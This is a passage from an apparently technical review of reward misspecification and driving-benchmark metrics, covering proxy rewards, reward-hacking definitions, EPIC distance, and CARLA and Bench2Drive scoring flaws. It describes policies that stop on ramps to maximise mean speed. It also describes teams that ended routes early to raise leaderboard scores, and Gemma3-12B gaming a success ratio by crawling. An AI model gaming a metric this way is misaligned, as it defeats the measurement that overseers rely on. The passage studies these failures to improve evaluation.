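The bound from likely rewards ranks the three policies in the order anyone would choose, but the worst-case bound puts the safe policy last. The worst-case bound compares how often each feature occurs in the demonstration and under the policy, then assumes that the reward puts all its weight on the feature with the largest difference. The safe policy spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, while collisions are too brief to change the counts much. The method based on likely rewards hardly ever samples a reward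 that depends only on staying out of the right lane, because the demonstrator used that lane freely and such a reward would explain the demonstration badly.

This is an impressive result from one short drive, but the test was easy. Brown and Niekum did not specify a true reward for it and relied on the obvious ranking of three very different policies. With these features and a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, so the gap of 0.24 between the safe policy and the careless one is small. The features also included collisions from the start. Without that feature, no sampled reward could have penalised collisions.

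As a stricter check, Brown and Niekum generated 200 small grid worlds with random true rewards. For a policy learned by Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, their upper bound on the true loss held in 98% of cases. An earlier theoretical bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as theirs was with one demonstration.

In the grid worlds, when the demonstrator took a random action a fifth of the time and Brown and Niekum set c to 50, the method treated mistakes as preferences and often underestimated the true loss. Values above 1 and up to 10 worked well. Brown and Niekum could see this only because they knew the true reward. Someone who applies the method to human drivers must choose c without this check, and too high a value would make a policy look safer than it is.

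### Cars that wait on the ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on plausible proxy rewards and scored them under a true reward that they specified. In their main traffic experiment, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can but slowing down when they get too close to the car ahead. The learned policy controls the acceleration of the remaining cars. Its inputs for each one are the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

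The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with the mean speed of all vehicles, which sounds like the same goal.

Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. Mean speed went up because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room. But commutes became much longer because the cars on the ramp never got onto the highway.

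An invented example shows how mean speed and mean trip time can rank the same two outcomes differently. Nine cars travel along a two-kilometre highway and one waits to join them. If it merges, the nine slow to 22 m/s and it drives at 20 m/s, so the mean speed is 21.8 m/s and the mean trip takes about 92 seconds. If it stays stopped, the nine drive at 25 m/s and the mean speed rises to 22.5 m/s, but the mean trip takes 132 seconds even if the stranded car's trip is counted as only ten minutes.

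Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In the merging task, larger networks scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward, which fell abruptly at a certain network size. A tester who checked mean speed only on the small networks would have seen cars that merge and had no warning of how the large networks would behave.

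Finer control had a similar effect in traffic. When the policy could set its acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of training length on an Atari game rather than in traffic. The plane in the game should survive and fly smoothly, but the proxy gives smoothness too little weight. Both rewards rose at first, but further training raised the proxy and lowered the true reward.

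Across all the tasks, five of nine flawed proxies lowered the true reward, including three of the four for traffic. Of those three, one was mean speed, one measured speed only near the merge, and one penalised lane changes too lightly. The fourth traffic proxy, which penalised acceleration too lightly, did not lower the true reward. A designer could not have told from the wording of the four traffic proxies which one was harmless.

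Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without the true reward. They compared each policy's actions with those of a small trusted policy and treated large differences as a warning. For the policies trained on mean speed, two of their three detectors were barely better than chance at separating acceptable policies from problematic ones, with AUCs of 52.7% and 55.4%. The third reached 71.4%, but no detector was reliable on every task.

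### Correlation among ordinary drivers

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that people who write a reward usually imagine some range of behaviour and choose a formula that works within it. Mean speed was a reasonable proxy for the true objective with the drivers its designers had in mind, because on a highway full of human drivers, faster traffic gets people home sooner.

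Their definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if, over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, its values correlate positively with those of the true reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy:

J(π, true reward) < J(base policy, true reward)

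The first condition excludes rewards that were never related to the goal. Under the second, a mediocre policy does not count as hacking if it still beats the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on the traffic simulator, using the negative of total commute time as the true reward. Mean speed correlated with this reward under human-like driving, as the definition requires. The table gives the median true return, in thousands, over five training runs.

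| Policy | True return |
|---|---|
| Human-like base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on mean speed | −57.38 |
| Trained on mean speed, with a penalty for straying from the base policy | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on mean speed made the result about 25 times worse than ordinary driving. Mean speed did correlate with the true objective, but the correlation described only the situations that ordinary drivers get into. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so that behaviour had almost no influence on the correlation. The optimised policy spent its time stopped on the ramp because this kept mean speed high.

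A theorem in the same paper makes this precise. Let r be the correlation, and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

where both gains are relative to the base policy and χ² measures how differently the new policy spends its time. To compute χ², take each situation and action that the new policy produces, divide its frequency by its frequency under the base policy, subtract 1, and average over the new policy's drives. A policy that spends all its time in half of the base policy's situations, and is there twice as often, has χ² = 1. If it confines itself to a fifth of them, χ² is 4. The theorem requires that the new policy never do anything that the base policy never does.

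With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.9, a policy with χ² = 1 is guaranteed a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 ≈ 0.38. With χ² = 4, the same proxy gain guarantees only that the true return falls by no more than 0.38. A policy that parks on the ramp has such a large χ² that the guarantee is useless.

The penalty in the third row of the table uses this result, and it recovers more than four-fifths of the improvement that training on the true reward achieves. However, Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true return, which a team without the true reward could not identify. Such a team could not use the formula for the ideal strength either, because it contains r, and computing r requires the true reward.

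Pan and colleagues had also measured correlation, but over whole drives by their own learned policies, and it was negative only for mean speed in the merging task. The two results are compatible because higher mean speed can go with shorter commutes among human drivers and with longer ones among cars that have learned to wait on ramps.

A correlation found in ordinary traffic is useful evidence for a researcher who only compares finished policies, as long as those policies get into ordinary situations. A policy can avoid these situations even if it was not trained on the indicator. In highway-env, Gemma3-12B was not trained on the success ratio, but it achieved 94% by crawling until the traffic had moved away. A tester can look for such cases without the true reward, for example by comparing how much time each policy and human drivers spend stopped or far below the speed of traffic.

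The definition itself is less helpful for ranking policies, because under it hacking occurs only if the policy that maximises the proxy scores below the base policy on the true objective. If five policies all beat the base policy but the proxy ranks them in exactly the wrong order, that does not count as hacking.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that the rewards its method repairs are not hackable in this sense, meaning that the policy that maximises a repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. This guarantee is useful for training, but it does not mean that the repaired reward ranks other policies correctly.

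### When a proxy can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, had set a much stricter standard. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. An unhackable proxy can still rate two policies as equal when their true returns differ.

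One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward gives one point for each room cleaned, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. The proxy looks like a safe simplification because, among the eight possible combinations of rooms, it never reverses the true ranking of any two.

Leaving a term out of the proxy reward stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on average under both rewards. One that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. A driving reward that leaves out comfort has the same problem, because the slightest gain in progress outweighs any amount of hard braking.

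The main theorem generalises this. It applies when there are finitely many situations and actions, rewards depend only on the current situation and action, and the set of policies includes some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. Under these conditions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same score. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

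The proof is short for policies that can remember a choice made at the start of a drive. If two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. A car can mix these two policies by tossing a weighted coin before each drive, and its average return rises in proportion to the probability of choosing the best one. For example, returns might range from 0 to 10 under the true reward and from 0 to 100 under the proxy.

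Suppose a third policy earns 6 under the true reward, the same as a 60% mixture, and 80 under the proxy, the same as an 80% mixture. The 70% mixture earns 7 and 70, so it is better than the third policy under the true reward but worse under the proxy. These two policies are a reversed pair, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy must therefore earn the same as a single mixture under both rewards, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

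No simplified driving reward can pass this test, but failing it is less serious than it sounds, because a reversal counts however small the loss and however unlikely anyone is to build the policies involved. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. They suggest a milder version that ignores pairs of policies whose true returns differ by less than a small amount.

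The result changes for a fixed, finite list of policies. Unless all of them behave identically, every true reward has at least one proxy that is not equivalent to it, distinguishes between policies and never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two policies. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse's later summary of the paper, explains that this is because a small enough change to a reward leaves the order of finitely many policies almost intact. According to the summary, the exception is unlikely to help in practice.

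The exception matters, though, to someone who only compares policies. The lane-change study by Wang and colleagues compared five learned policies, which make ten pairs. Its hand-written reward only has to rank the policies correctly in those ten pairs, not judge all possible driving. The theorem shows that such a reward exists, but the one the researchers wrote may not qualify. To check, they would need another judgement of each pair, such as the success ratio or people's preferences. A sixth policy would add five new pairs, and the reward could rank those wrongly even if it ranked the first ten correctly.

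### The distance between two rewards

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) measures how much two rewards differ, rather than testing whether they ever disagree. Its distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the rewards directly, without training or running a policy.

The first step removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best, namely the harmless kind of shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Each reward R for moving from s to s′ by action a becomes

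R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are situations and actions drawn at random from distributions that the researcher chooses. If someone adds shaping to R, the terms in the expectation change by exactly the opposite amount, so the result stays the same.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

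EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that correlate perfectly, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward. If D is the distance between the true reward and the proxy, the best policy for the proxy loses at most

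16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and K expresses how well the chosen transitions cover what the policies do. The condition is that no transition may occur, at any time step, more than K times as often under either reward's best policy as in the chosen set. If one of those policies parks on ramps and the set contains no parked cars, no K satisfies the condition and the bound does not apply.

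The bound is loose even when it applies. Suppose that each step's reward is between −1 and 1, with a typical size of 1, that γ is 0.9 and that K is 10. No policy can lose more than 20 in total, and the bound is 1,600 × D. The bound is informative only when D is below 0.0125, which requires a correlation above 0.9996.

A high correlation can also hide a serious disagreement about crashes. Suppose two rewards agree exactly on ordinary driving, where their standard deviation is 1, but one subtracts 10 for a crash and the other subtracts 1. If one transition in 10,000 is a crash, the two correlate at 0.996 even before any adjustment. Including more crashes would make the disagreement visible, so the correlation depends heavily on which transitions the researcher chooses.

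The original bound covers only the best policy for each reward, which a tester with five finished policies may not have. *STARC* (2023) extends it to any two policies. If the proxy ranks the second at least as high as the first, the true return lost by choosing the second is at most an amount that again depends on the EPIC distance. But *STARC* also objects that the bound is absolute, when people need to know how much they might lose relative to what was available. For example, a loss of 5 points is small if the policies' true returns differ by thousands, but large if they differ by only 6.

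A large distance between two indicators, on the other hand, is not enough reason for a tester to discard either one. Gleave and colleagues point out that if a car's actions had no influence on what happened next, every policy would earn the same return and no proxy could do harm. *STARC* shows that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even when they rank all policies identically in every environment.

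EPIC measures the distance between two rewards, but in real driving the true one is unknown. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the candidate rewards with each other and looking for clusters, since a reward that several methods produce independently is more likely to be correct. That independence is doubtful for hand-written driving rewards. Seven of the nine that Knox and colleagues checked score a crash halfway along the route higher than staying parked, so a cluster of published rewards could easily reflect a shared mistake.

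## The CARLA driving score and the Bench2Drive benchmark

CARLA is an open-source city driving simulator. Many research teams compete on its composite score, so a flaw in the formula affects them all. Until March 2025, the leading policies could raise their scores by stopping partway along the route.

The CARLA simulator contains towns with traffic, traffic lights and changing weather, and it supplies camera, laser and radar readings from the car under test. In the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, policies drive routes that the entrants have not seen. Scripted scenarios start along the way, such as a pedestrian running into the road or roadworks blocking the lane. The test is closed-loop, so a policy that drifts out of its lane has to recover by itself.

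### Completion multiplied by penalties

The driving score for a route is R × P. R is the percentage of the route that the car completes, excluding any stretch it drives off the road. P is a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The final score is the mean over all routes, with a maximum of 100.

The leaderboard has computed P in two ways. In version 2.0, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies P by a fixed number below 1. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current rules, replace the product with

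P = 1 / (1 + Σ c × n)

where n is the number of infractions of one type, c is the coefficient for that type, and the sum runs over all types.

| Infraction | Version 2.0: multiply P by | Version 2.1: coefficient c | Version 2.1: P after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
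| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Exceeding a scenario's time limit | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic can lower the score as much as running a red light, and speed is checked at every quarter of the route. A policy therefore can't get a high score by driving very slowly, the way Gemma3-12B did on highway-env.

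The first infraction reduces P by almost the same amount in both versions, but repeated infractions reduce it much less in version 2.1. Five collisions with vehicles reduce P to 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08 under the old formula and to 1/4.5 ≈ 0.22 under the new one.

Both versions penalize crashes lightly. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that drives half the route safely and stops. A car that hits another vehicle halfway and goes no further scores about 30, and a parked car scores 0. The driving score therefore ranks a crash above staying parked, the same error that Knox and colleagues found in seven of the nine rewards they tested.

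Researchers also change the weights. *LangProp* (2024) reports results on Longest6, a CARLA benchmark with long routes and dense traffic. Longest6 removes the penalty for running stop signs, so its driving score is a different measure from the leaderboard's score of the same name.

### Why stopping early paid

Under the old formula, driving further raised R but gave the car more chances to lower P. Suppose that a policy commits L infractions per route on average, at random and at a steady rate, and that each multiplies the score by c. After a share R of the route, the number of infractions N follows a Poisson distribution with mean LR, and the average of cᴺ is exp(−L(1 − c)R). On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected score is

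R × exp(−L(1 − c)R)

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at R = 1/(L(1 − c)). If this is below 1, the policy does best by stopping there.

With c = 0.6, the value for hitting a vehicle, stopping early raises the expected score once a policy averages more than 2.5 infractions per route. At L = 5, the expected score peaks at 0.18 halfway along the route and falls to 0.14 by the end. The relative gain from stopping is much larger at L = 20, where the expected score peaks at 0.046 an eighth of the way along and falls to 0.0003 by the end.

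Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, derived a similar formula and used it in the competition. Their policy, TransFuser++, had an average penalty factor of 0.43 per kilometre. For test routes averaging 10.3 kilometres, they calculated that it would score best by stopping after 1.18 kilometres, and that any policy with a factor below 0.907 per kilometre would gain by stopping early.

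In a test on 20 long validation routes, stopping the car after one kilometre raised the driving score from 0.96 to 5.10, even though the car drove no better and the share of the route completed fell from 69% to 11%.

Zimmerlin's (2024) master's thesis, *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, describes how the competition entry ended routes early. The program used the car's speed sensor to estimate the distance travelled. After 1.5 kilometres it set the target speed to zero and waited for the simulator to end the route, which happens when a car has stood still for 180 seconds. The team chose 1.5 kilometres instead of 1.18 because early results suggested that the test routes had fewer scenarios per kilometre than the validation routes. The entry came second in the 2024 challenge's main track and first in the track that also supplies a detailed map.

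CarLLaVA, which led the main track, acknowledged using the same strategy. It completed 18.1% of the route on average, and no other high-ranking entry completed more. Zimmerlin concludes that all of them stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. Low completion rates alone are weaker evidence of a deliberate strategy than an acknowledgement, since a poor policy can also get stuck or lose its way after a kilometre.

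The teams optimised the driving score without needing it as a training reward. They added a stopping rule to an already trained policy, and this rule would be useless to anyone who wanted to reach the end of the route.

### The new formula

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed computing the penalty from the number of infractions per kilometre instead of the total number of infractions. The penalty then stays about the same as the car keeps driving, and the score rises in proportion to the distance covered. In the thesis, TransFuser++ scores 5.02 under this rule if it keeps driving and 0.98 if it stops after a kilometre.

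The CARLA competition's organisers instead changed the penalty formula in version 2.1. They explained that entrants were looking for the best moment to stop rather than improving their policies. The new formula took effect in March 2025, and the organisers advised against comparing scores between versions 2.0 and 2.1. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that the highest score under version 2.0 was 6.8 out of 100.

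When infractions occur at a steady rate, the new formula removes the incentive to stop early. A policy that averages five vehicle collisions per route has an expected score of 22 if it stops halfway and 26 if it finishes. But stopping early can still raise the score if the difficult part of the route comes late. A car that has driven 60% of a route without an infraction scores 60 if it stops. If it continues, hits one vehicle and finishes, it scores 58.8. A policy that could recognise a junction it usually handles badly would therefore score slightly higher by stopping before it.

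### Rewarded for being in the wrong lane

An earlier criticism of the leaderboard was that its score does not count some infractions. *End-to-end Methods for Autonomous Driving in Simulation* (Huang, 2021), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, compared two policies on a route that turns right onto a highway and later passes an exit. The first policy correctly turned into the rightmost lane. When the exit lane split off, it drifted into the exit, and the simulator ended the run because the car had left its route.

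The second policy turned into the wrong lane and later moved further left without being instructed to. It was then far from the exit, so it drove past and completed the route. It scored higher, but it never faced the situation in which the first policy failed. Huang points out that without the exit, the first policy might have driven the rest of the route better.

Huang also found the scripted scenarios repetitive. In one, a pedestrian always ran out from behind the same red vending machine, which appeared just before the scenario and vanished afterwards. A policy could avoid the collision by learning to stop for vending machines. Outside the scripted scenarios, the routes had no pedestrians.

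One of Huang's suggested remedies was to return a car to its route whenever it leaves and count the resets. Another was to replace the long routes with many short, varied and difficult scenarios that a policy either passes or fails. Huang acknowledges that people disagree about how best to measure good driving. A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) later designed another metric for CARLA, called QED, whose scores for different drivers were similar to the average human evaluator's, although individual evaluators disagreed widely.

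### Bench2Drive and short routes

Bench2Drive, a 2024 benchmark that also runs on CARLA, resembles Huang's second remedy. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one safety-critical scenario. Researchers can report results separately for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs, so a policy's weaknesses are easier to find than on a ten-kilometre route.

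A policy can score much higher on short routes than on long ones. The leaderboard's long routes contain around 100 scenarios each. A policy that keeps an average of 95% of its score in each scenario scores 95 on a route with one scenario, but under the old formula it scores only 100 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 on a route with 100. Zimmerlin and colleagues measured a similar drop. Versions of TransFuser++ that had never trained on a particular town scored about 85 on short routes there and 1.08 on long ones. Even PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that can read other road users' positions directly from the simulator, fell from 99 to 40.

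A driving score therefore means little without the length of the route and the number of scenarios. Short routes also spread the scores over more of the scale. On long routes, nearly every learned policy scores in the bottom few points, where a stopping rule affects the score more than the quality of the driving does.

Bench2Drive reports four numbers for each policy:

- The driving score is the mean of completion multiplied by penalties.
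- The success ratio is the share of routes with a perfect driving score of 100.
- Efficiency compares the car's speed with that of the surrounding traffic.
- Comfort is the share of one-second segments in which acceleration, turning and jerk stay within limits taken from human driving.

### What counts as a success

CARLA studies define success in quite different ways, so a success ratio may not be easier to interpret than a product of weights. Huang describes the two older definitions in the table below, and Zimmerlin and colleagues give Bench2Drive's. The last comes from *InDRiVE*, in which Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained a policy to explore unfamiliar situations before giving it any driving task.

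| Benchmark or study | What a successful car must do |
|---|---|
| CoRL2017 | Reach the goal in the time that an optimal path would take at 10 km/h |
| NoCrash | Reach the goal in time without a major collision |
| Bench2Drive | Complete the route with no infraction that lowers the driving score |
| InDRiVE | Reach the destination within 1,000 decisions, with no collision, no crossing of a lane marking, no driving the wrong way and no leaving the road |

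A car might run a red light, cross a lane marking to pass a parked van and reach its destination in time without touching anything. This drive would count as a success under CoRL2017 and NoCrash, although NoCrash would report the red light separately. It would fail on Bench2Drive because of the red light and in InDRiVE because of the lane marking.

InDRiVE's rule is the strictest about lanes. Applied to Bench2Drive, it would fail every car that uses the next lane to pass an obstacle, which some of the scenarios require. But it does not count running a red light or a stop sign as a failure. InDRiVE also fixes the brake at zero to keep the set of actions small, so its policy can slow down only by coasting. After a little training on collision avoidance, the policy still succeeded in 100% of episodes on the straight and right-turn routes.

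That result is reasonable evidence of steady steering and keeping clear of other cars on simple routes. It is not comparable to the 67% that TransFuser++ achieved on Bench2Drive, where a car has to stop for lights, give way and get around obstacles.

### A car that ignores its sensors

A driving score near 50 out of 100 can reflect very little driving skill. In *Comfortably Stuck*, a study of Bench2Drive, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested a car that travels at a constant 5 metres per second, ignores every sensor and steers only towards the next point on the route. It scored 48.57 on Dev10, a ten-route subset that researchers use during development.

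The penalties make the score less surprising. A car that completes a short route but hits one vehicle keeps about 60 points. A blind car can therefore get a respectable score by finishing most routes, even if it has collisions.

UniAD and VAD, two of the field's most-cited learned models, scored 53.42 and 52.37 on the same routes. Each succeeded on three of the ten, and the blind car succeeded on two. So on this subset the driving score hardly distinguishes either model from a car that only follows the route.

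Part of the reason lies in the harness, the software that runs the test. UniAD and VAD plan a path, and a controller in the harness turns that path into steering. The default controller computes one steering angle towards a point about four metres along the model's path and another towards the next route point. It uses the second whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off its line. This was meant to reduce noise on straight roads and help with sudden turns, but in some scenarios the controller overrode the model in more than half of frames.

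Guan and colleagues count Bench2Drive among the benchmarks researchers introduced because distance from a recorded path does not measure, among other things, a policy's recovery from its own mistakes. When the harness steers back towards the route, it corrects those mistakes for the policy. It can also prevent a sharp swerve round an obstacle, because the angle towards the route point is shallower.

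Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reran both models without the override. They then corrected the spacing of the navigation points by changing the harness to place them at roughly the training distance. The next point was usually about 5 metres ahead of the car in the training data but typically 65 metres ahead in UniAD's tests, so the model had been receiving instructions unlike those it had learned from.

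| Driver on ten routes | Driving score | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | 20% |
| UniAD, default harness | 53.42 | 30% |
| UniAD, override removed | 19.76 | 0% |
| UniAD, both corrections | 26.06 | 10% |
| VAD, default harness | 52.37 | 30% |
| VAD, override removed | 52.49 | 30% |
| VAD, both corrections | 59.32 | 30% |

Under the default harness, the two models look equal. With both corrections, VAD's score is more than twice UniAD's. With only ten routes, each success moves the success ratio by ten percentage points, but a 34-point fall in driving score is hard to attribute to luck. The blind car relied on the route point throughout, so the comparison with UniAD wasn't on equal terms, and UniAD's fall below it doesn't mean that UniAD's sensors made it drive worse than a blind car.

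The override affects only models that pass their planned path to the default controller. Two of the eight models in the study, UniAD and VAD, did this. The researchers did not check whether the other six had been trained with differently placed navigation points.

### Comfortable because it is stationary

The comfort measure had worse problems. Bench2Drive took it from nuPlan, an earlier benchmark, which checks six quantities against thresholds taken from human driving: acceleration along and across the direction of travel, yaw rate (how fast the car turns), yaw acceleration (how fast that rate changes), jerk along the direction of travel and overall jerk. Bench2Drive cuts each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable only if all six quantities stay within their thresholds throughout. The comfort score is the percentage of comfortable segments, averaged over routes.

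Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found several errors in the calculation:

- CARLA records 20 readings a second, but the program assumes 10, so its jerk and yaw figures are on the wrong scale.
- The program smooths the readings over 7 frames, or about a third of a second. nuPlan smooths acceleration over 0.8 seconds and computes jerk over 1.5. The shorter window leaves in noise that passengers would not feel, and this raises the measured jerk.
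- CARLA gives yaw rates in degrees per second, but the thresholds are in radians, which makes the car appear to turn about 57 times too fast. A gentle bend at 10 degrees per second counts as 10 radians per second, or more than one and a half full spins every second.
- The figure that the program treats as yaw acceleration is only a smoothed yaw rate.
- The program smooths each one-second segment separately, which creates artificial jolts at the edges.

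The paper attributes some of the excess jerk to the wrong sampling rate. But this error alone would halve the jerk, because it divides the change between two readings by an interval twice as long as the real one. The short window and the separate smoothing are more likely causes. With all these errors combined, almost every segment with a moving car counted as uncomfortable, while a stationary car passed every check.

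Even with the arithmetic corrected, the comfort score gives credit for waiting, because it measures the share of seconds that are comfortable and counts stopped seconds as comfortable. Suppose one car drives a 150-metre route in 30 seconds, 15 of them comfortable. It scores 50%. A second car drives the first 50 metres just as smoothly in 10 seconds, then gets stuck behind an obstacle for 50 seconds. It has 5 comfortable seconds while moving and 50 while stopped, so it scores 55/60, or 92%.

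The researchers therefore divided each route into 100 stretches of equal length, between one and two metres each. A stretch is comfortable if every reading on it is within the thresholds, and a car that stands still adds no new stretches. They also pooled the stretches from all routes, so that a drive ending after ten metres would count for less than a completed one. In the example, both cars would now score about 50%.

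They ran eight models on all 220 routes and computed comfort in three ways. The results for UniAD and VAD include both corrections to the harness.

| Model | Original comfort | Errors fixed, by the second | Errors fixed, by distance | Time stationary | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.28 | 79.06 | 72.93 | 45.67% | 37.58 |
| VAD | 45.95 | 56.84 | 37.21 | 47.64% | 46.18 |
| Orion | 14.76 | 70.24 | 75.98 | 23.07% | 75.33 |
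| CaRL | 22.81 | 61.36 | 71.84 | 24.76% | 81.82 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.75 | 23.50 | 50.28 | 7.08% | 87.17 |
| SimLingo | 31.71 | 36.80 | 25.86 | 32.16% | 87.68 |
| TFv6 | 19.58 | 25.97 | 29.20 | 19.83% | 94.47 |
| PDM-Lite | 22.77 | 32.57 | 35.82 | 20.43% | 96.59 |

The original comfort score correlated strongly with the share of time a model spent stationary (r = 0.97). Fixing the errors lowered the correlation to 0.66, and scoring by distance lowered it to 0.06. VAD, originally the most comfortable model, dropped to fifth, and SimLingo dropped from third to last. SparseDriveV2, which spent the least time stationary, rose from last to fourth.

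Aghajanzadeh and colleagues designed the new score to ignore time at rest, so they don't treat the low correlation as independent evidence that it measures comfort better. As a separate check, they compared comfort with efficiency, expecting faster driving to be less comfortable. The new score showed this pattern (r = −0.69), but the original showed it only weakly (r = −0.41).

Under the original comfort score, comfort fell as driving score rose (r = −0.73), which seemed to suggest that handling difficult scenarios required a rough ride. With the corrected comfort score, and after adjusting for speed, the researchers found no sign of this trade-off. The original score would have produced the pattern even if skilled models drove as smoothly as poor ones, because a model that gets stuck completes less of its route and spends more time at rest.

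The researchers call the correlations with efficiency indicative rather than conclusive, because they have only eight models, and they cannot rule out a weaker trade-off. The headline correlations also come from only eight models. A standard 95% interval around 0.97 runs from about 0.8 to 0.99, so the original measure correlated strongly with standing still. The interval around 0.06 runs from about −0.7 to 0.7, so a substantial correlation could remain.

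Scoring by distance also leaves out any road that a car never reaches. UniAD has the second-highest corrected comfort but succeeds on only 11% of routes. If the opening metres of a route are easier than the scenario that follows, a car that often stops before the scenario still has an advantage.

### How large a difference has to be

Chance also affects the driving score. Zimmerlin and colleagues submitted identical policies to the leaderboard more than once and got scores that differed by over 1 point, at a time when the best entries scored between 5 and 7. Their policy scored 5.2 when trained on all their data and 5.6 when trained on a filtered half, a difference well within that variation.

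Driving scores vary less on short routes. Zimmerlin trained most versions of the policy three times with different random seeds and tested them on 400 short routes, where the standard deviation of the driving score was at most 1.7. Filtering the data lowered the mean score from 84.8 to 83.7, which could easily be noise. Changing the expert that supplied the demonstrations raised it from 78.9 to 84.8, which is probably more than noise.

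The second result complicates comparisons between models. The adjusted expert braked later and more sharply, when a pedestrian was already in plain view, which made its behaviour easier to copy. It also drove somewhat more slowly, though Zimmerlin thinks this mattered less. The learned policy gained 5.9 points without any change to its design. On Bench2Drive, TransFuser++ scored 84.21 and the next-best learned model 64.22, but the two learned from different experts. The gap therefore measures the whole training procedure, and Zimmerlin and colleagues believe the better expert accounts for part of it.

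The composite score works well when models differ widely, as they do on Bench2Drive, where driving scores have ranged from 18 for the weakest published model to 97 for the rule-based expert. In the 2026 results, the driving score and the success ratio put all eight models in the same order, from UniAD, with 11% success, to PDM-Lite, with 91%. The two measures aren't independent, since a success is a perfect driving score, but their agreement shows that the order doesn't depend on the exact penalty for each infraction. The test is also closed-loop, apart from the steering override, and anyone can run it, which let outsiders find that override, the stopping incentive and the comfort errors.

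The driving score is much less useful for comparing models that have similar scores. With 220 routes, a success ratio of 70% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the success ratios of SparseDriveV2 (70.0%) and SimLingo (71.2%) are statistically indistinguishable. Their driving scores differ by half a point. On corrected comfort, which the driving score leaves out, SparseDriveV2 leads by 24 points.

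## Scores computed from recorded driving

Testing one model in CARLA takes hours, and according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* the driving score varies by about 5 points between runs of the same model. Computing a score from recordings of human driving takes far less time, and the result hardly varies. But the test is open-loop, so the policy never has to recover from its own mistakes. How well such a score predicts closed-loop driving depends on what it measures and on whether the policy was trained to raise it.

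### Distance from the human driver's path

Prediction error measures distance from an expert, here a human driver. If pₜ is the planned position at time t, hₜ is the human's position and T is the number of points in time, the average error is

(1/T) Σ ‖pₜ − hₜ‖

The formula does not account for the direction of the error. A plan that ends a metre short of the human driver's position has the same final error as one that ends a metre to the left, where a cyclist may be riding.

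In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) ran an early, careful test of whether such errors predict how well a model drives. They trained 45 models in CARLA to steer from camera images by imitating an automated expert. The models differed in network depth, training procedure and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours. The researchers measured each model's steering error on recordings at several stages of training, then had it drive 25 trips among traffic and pedestrians.

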